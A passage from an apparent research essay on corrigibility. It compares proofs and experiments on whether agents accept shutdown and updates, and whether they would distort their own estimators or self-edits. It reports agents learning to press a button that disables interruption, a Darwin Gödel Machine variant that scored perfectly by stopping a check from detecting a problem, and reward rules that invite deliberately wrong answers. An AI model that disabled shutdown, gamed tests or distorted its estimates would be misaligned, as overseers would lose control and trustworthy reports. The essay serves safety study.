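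He tested the transformation on small grids. In one test, each agent had to cross a tile that sent an authorised shutdown signal 90% of the time. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of cases in one version of the grid and 92% in another. None of the four alternatives exceeded 10%. In a second test, agents picked fruit and could receive an update that made them avoid unripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agents accepted an update in 98% of trials, but agents that simply received a large reward for accepting did so in 96%. The agents in these tests could move and accept or reject updates, but they could not alter their own predictions, so he did not test the argument about distorted beliefs.

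### Separate safety rewards and learning error

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent five separate rewards, or *utility heads*. From heaviest to lightest, they are for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a serious breach of safety. In a single-turn version of the off-switch game, every optimal agent therefore waits for approval, whether it knows more than the human or less.

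The reward for waiting depends only on the agent's action, so changing the estimator can't affect it. But the rewards for protecting the switch and avoiding irreversible effects depend on the agent's beliefs. The agent forecasts what will happen after its action and what would happen if it did nothing, and loses reward in proportion to the difference. Suppose moving a shelf would block access to the off switch and cut the chance that the switch works from 1 to 0.2. The penalty should be 0.8, but it would be zero if the estimator predicted no effect on the switch. Nayebi suggests a further penalty for changing the agent's values or their weights, but it doesn't cover changes to the estimator.

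He considers an agent that proposes a flawed sensor and argues that it would lose reward, because the environment, not the agent's policy, determines what would happen if the agent did nothing, and separate monitors could estimate this. That protects the inaction side of the comparison, but the forecast of what will happen after the action still comes from the agent.

Nayebi also bounds the chance of a safety failure when the agent has learned its rewards imperfectly. In the single-turn game, this chance is at most

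(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where each Δ is a safety margin that depends on the weights. Suppose the weights are 11, 8, 6, 5 and 1, task rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the penalty for an irreversible effect is at least 0.5. The margins are then 3, 5 and 0.5. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most about 13%.

The abstract describes the learning error as a mean squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in *every* possible history, which is a much stronger condition. If an agent misjudged its reward by 1 in one of 10,000 equally likely histories and was right in the rest, its mean squared error would be only 0.0001, but the theorem would still have to use an error of 1. An estimator that is accurate in ordinary situations but badly wrong about the off switch therefore doesn't meet the condition.

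Over many turns the requirements are stricter. Each margin must exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is here the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task reward. The margin for irreversible effects is always smaller than the weight on avoiding them, which is the smallest safety weight and so less than a quarter of B. The condition can therefore hold only if 2γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/4, which requires γ to be below 1/9. This limit excludes even more of the agents that plan ahead than Armstrong's does, since he could bound his second payment, D, only for γ below 0.5. The bound also grows quickly with the number of turns. With γ = 0.05, it includes a factor of 421 for three turns and 168,421 for five.

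Nayebi treats deliberate tampering separately. If an adversary can rewrite the agent, no program can decide in every case whether the result will ever violate corrigibility, because such a program would solve the halting problem. Auditors can still efficiently check a limited number of turns for violations.

### The assumptions side by side

The last column of the table concerns an agent that could change its estimator or otherwise interfere with the calculation, a possibility that most of the proofs exclude.

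| Proposal | Is the estimator fixed? | Who computes what makes correction acceptable? | What if the agent could alter the computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and O'Rourke | Yes, it is the true environment | The agent computes C | It could inflate C, and would lose nothing by deleting it |
| Holtman | Yes, and perfect in the proofs | The agent computes the payment with a predictor outside the world | It could inflate the payment by building a device, unless the proof's assumptions hold |
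| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Yes, but the robot learns from the human's decision | The robot computes the value of waiting | It gains nothing from distortion, but greater confidence can end its deference |
| Hudson | Yes in the theorems, learned in the tests | The agent or a critic predicts the value of rejecting updates | The change comes too late to raise its reward |
| Nayebi | No, but its errors must stay within a limit | A fixed rule rewards waiting, and the agent forecasts its effects on the switch and the world | It would still wait, but could hide other harm from the penalties |

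## Evidence from systems that change their own predictors or code

Some existing systems can rewrite their own code, and a few can change the learned numbers that produce their predictions. If such a system ends up with a better predictor, the cause could be *selection*, in which an outside process tries variants and keeps or reinforces those that score well. It could also be *foresight*, in which the agent predicts that a new predictor would earn it more reward and so switches to it. Armstrong's guessing game involves foresight, because the agent switches on turn 1, before it has used either estimator to make a guess.

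Selection can produce the same result without any such prediction. Suppose designers gave each of a thousand copies of the guessing agent ρ₁ or ρ₂ at random, then kept copying the high scorers. Almost every copy would soon use ρ₂, even if none could tell that ρ₂ was better. A rising score therefore doesn't show that an agent foresaw the gain.

### Whisky and gold

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small test environments, including one in which an agent can impair itself. The agent earns 50 for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode, and loses 1 on every step. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky for a reward of 5. The whisky raises its exploration rate, the share of steps on which it acts at random, to 0.9. The agent then takes much longer to reach the gold, so drinking lowers its total reward.

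Leike and colleagues trained two versions of a learning algorithm called Rainbow. The version that used Sarsa learned to avoid the whisky, while the version that used Q-learning drank it and earned less. Sarsa counts what the agent actually does after drinking, which is mostly to stumble around. Q-learning values the whisky as if the agent would then walk straight to the gold. Before the cost of steps, that makes the whisky route look worth 55 instead of 50. This is the mistake of the "ignorant" agent, which judges a change to itself as though its later actions would stay the same. (A third algorithm, A2C, doesn't explore in this way, so the test doesn't apply to it.)

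The same feature of Q-learning helped in another of these environments, where the agent has to cross a tile that stops it half the time but can press a button to disable the interruption. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow with Q-learning was indifferent to interruptions. Designers who want an agent to accept interruption but avoid damaging itself can't get both from this feature.

The whisky changes how the agent acts, not how it estimates probabilities, so the environment tests a related problem. It also doesn't test foresight, because the Sarsa agent learned to avoid the whisky by experiencing its effects during a million steps of training.

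Later versions still test only learning from experience. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes the whisky to the agent only as an "item" worth 5 and doesn't mention random actions. To test foresight, the description would have to explain the whisky's effect before the agent's first choice.

### A model that writes its own training data

A language model uses its *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, to assign probabilities to the next piece of text. The weights therefore act as its probability estimator, but they also determine what it writes, so changing them changes both its predictions and its behaviour.

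In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to direct its own further training. In one experiment, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", a list of statements that follow from the passage. The system trains the model further on the passage and the list, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the text. The system reinforces the self-edit that led to the most accurate answers, out of several written for the same passage.

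Training on the passage alone gave an accuracy of 33.5%. Adding self-edits from a model that hadn't yet learned to write them raised this to 39.7%, and two rounds of reinforcement raised it to 47.0%. In a second experiment, on simple visual puzzles, the model chose settings for its own training. Reinforcement raised its successes from 8 to 29 out of 40 attempts (20% to 72.5%), but there were only eight test puzzles, with five attempts at each.

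These results show that rewarding later performance can favour changes that improve a predictor. The system selects these changes by trying every self-edit and measuring the result, so the model never has to predict how much an edit will help or decide whether to leave its weights alone.

Zweiger and colleagues also applied self-edits for several passages in sequence, and accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. The reward had depended only on questions about the newest passage, so training did not reward the model for preserving what it already knew. An agent with foresight would have taken that loss into account if it expected more questions about the earlier passages.

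### Code that survives testing

The Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit code. In each cycle, an agent studies its own test results, proposes an improvement and rewrites its code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks.

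The system archives every version that still runs and can edit code, even if it scores badly, but high-scoring versions are more likely to produce the next one. After 80 cycles, the best score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements also carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system hadn't used during the search, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

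The language model stayed fixed, so the system changed only how the agent used its predictor. In one change, the agent made several attempts at a task and asked a language model to pick the best. This came closest to a new estimator because it altered how the agent judged its own answers.

The agent may use some foresight when it proposes changes, since it has to guess which would help, but test scores and a fixed selection rule determine which versions have descendants. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded both. In a separate experiment, one version earned a perfect score by stopping the measure from detecting a problem instead of fixing the problem.

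Successors have changed the search procedure. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system rewrite the procedure that generates its modifications, part of which could not previously be changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of all of a version's descendants. Like a value function, this measure takes into account more than the next score, but it is part of the search procedure and not a forecast by the agent.

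### Models that edit their own weights

The self-edits in *Self-Adapting Language Models* only supply data and settings, and an ordinary training algorithm computes the new weights. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), the model instead writes a program that changes its weights directly. In each of five generations, eight separate sessions each produced one candidate edit. The system scored the edits on 500 hidden maths problems, with four answers per problem, and adopted the best one if it improved on the current model.

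Accuracy on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. On 500 other problems that played no part in the selection, it rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The gain may have been smaller on these problems because picking the highest of eight noisy scores tends to select lucky ones, much as Holtman's agent would pick plans that its predictor overrates. One of the four adopted edits had improved the selection score by only 0.10 points, which is two answers. The model's own judgement never determines whether the system adopts an edit, so foresight cannot be the deciding factor.

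In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model with 27 billion weights read them, write new values and compare the edited version with the original on practice problems. In the main experiment, the system also tested each finished edit on a reserved set of problems, and the model then chose whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. Two of the three edits it submitted produced statistically significant gains, and the better one raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another. The edits also reduced the number of answers that hit the length limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. Some of the gain may therefore come from finishing more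 answers rather than from better predictions.

Smaller models from the same family did much worse. One with 9 billion weights ran 18 tests and then submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. One with 4 billion weights kept adding edits that failed its tests, but eventually withdrew them all. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents doing tasks in a simulated household, where only the largest of four models found an edit that held up.

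Of these experiments, the one by Fan and colleagues is closest to the guessing game. The unedited model evaluates the edited one, as ρ₁ evaluates ρ₂, and can refuse to switch. But it is given the edited model's test results before it decides, whereas Armstrong's agent relies on ρ₁'s predictions about ρ₂. The model is also instructed to find an edit that improves performance, and to leave its weights alone if it can't, so it could be following instructions rather than pursuing future reward. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a predictor can recognise an improved version of itself than that it would seek one out.

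A more direct test would be to tell an agent how reliable a new predictor is and what the penalty is for switching to it, without telling the agent to improve. In the guessing game with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.18, the agent should switch only if the new predictor is right more than 70% of the time. If an agent switched at about that threshold on its first attempt, and the threshold moved when the penalty changed, that would be evidence of foresight.

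### What right-or-wrong rewards do to probabilities

In the guessing game, an agent can gain reward without making its probabilities more accurate, because the reward depends only on its guess. Language models often learn to reason under a similar rule, which rewards a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with one that also scores the model's stated confidence.

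If *q* is the stated probability that the answer is correct, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, claiming certainty earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while stating 0.6 earns 0.36. If the reward were instead 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, both would earn 0.6 on average.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They grouped the model's answers by stated confidence and measured *calibration error*, the average gap between the confidence in each group and the share of its answers that were correct. The table also gives averages over six datasets that the training didn't use.

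| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward that also scores confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward left the model badly calibrated in both settings, although its calibration was better than the base model's on HotpotQA and worse on the other datasets. A model that always claimed certainty would have a calibration error of 0.37 at 63% accuracy and 0.46 at 53.9% accuracy, and both figures match the table. The model's confidence also did no better than chance at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones. The most likely explanation is that it claimed near-certainty throughout, and that its calibration improved on HotpotQA because more of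 its answers were correct.

Scoring confidence almost eliminated the error on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. The reward mattered more than the instructions. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence score had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

Neither model chose its reward or its estimator, so this is evidence about training, not foresight. It also concerns the probabilities a model states, which may differ from those that guide its answers.

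### Rewards that depend on estimates

Like Armstrong's compensatory reward C, a reward for calibration depends on the agent's own estimates, and the agent can also exploit it if it is badly designed. If the reward scored only confidence, a model could earn the maximum by deliberately answering wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that their combined reward removes this incentive. An honest answer with a probability *p* of being correct earns p² on average, while a deliberately wrong one earns 0.

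Suppose the designers replaced the squared penalty with a logarithmic one, which adds ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with q = 0, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic rule can encourage wrong answers in this way because its penalty has no upper limit.

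A model that did this would change its answers to make them easier to predict, but its estimates would be accurate, because zero confidence is correct for an answer that is sure to be wrong. Armstrong's agent, by contrast, gains by making its estimates false. A scoring rule penalizes false estimates by comparing each estimate with what happens. C involves no such comparison, because its first term estimates what the agent would have earned if the change of goal had failed, which nobody observes when the change succeeds.

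None of these experiments compensates an agent with reward for a change of goal, so none tests whether it would distort its estimates to collect that compensation. Holtman's simulated car factory did include compensation, but the agent there couldn't alter its predictor. A simple test could use Armstrong's coin toss, with an agent choosing between the 50/50 estimator and one certain of heads in three versions of the game: with no compensation, with C alone, and with both C and his second reward term, D. An agent that understood the rules and had foresight would prefer the false estimator only in the version with C alone.

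Selection could produce the same distortion in an agent with no foresight. If designers trained agents on total reward, including C, agents that happened to be certain of heads would average a reward of 1.5, while agents with the 50/50 estimator would average 0.5, so training would favour the false belief. D might not prevent this, because Armstrong's agent receives D when its own action replaces its estimator, and here the training process would make the change. The designers would have to include a similar correction in the training score.
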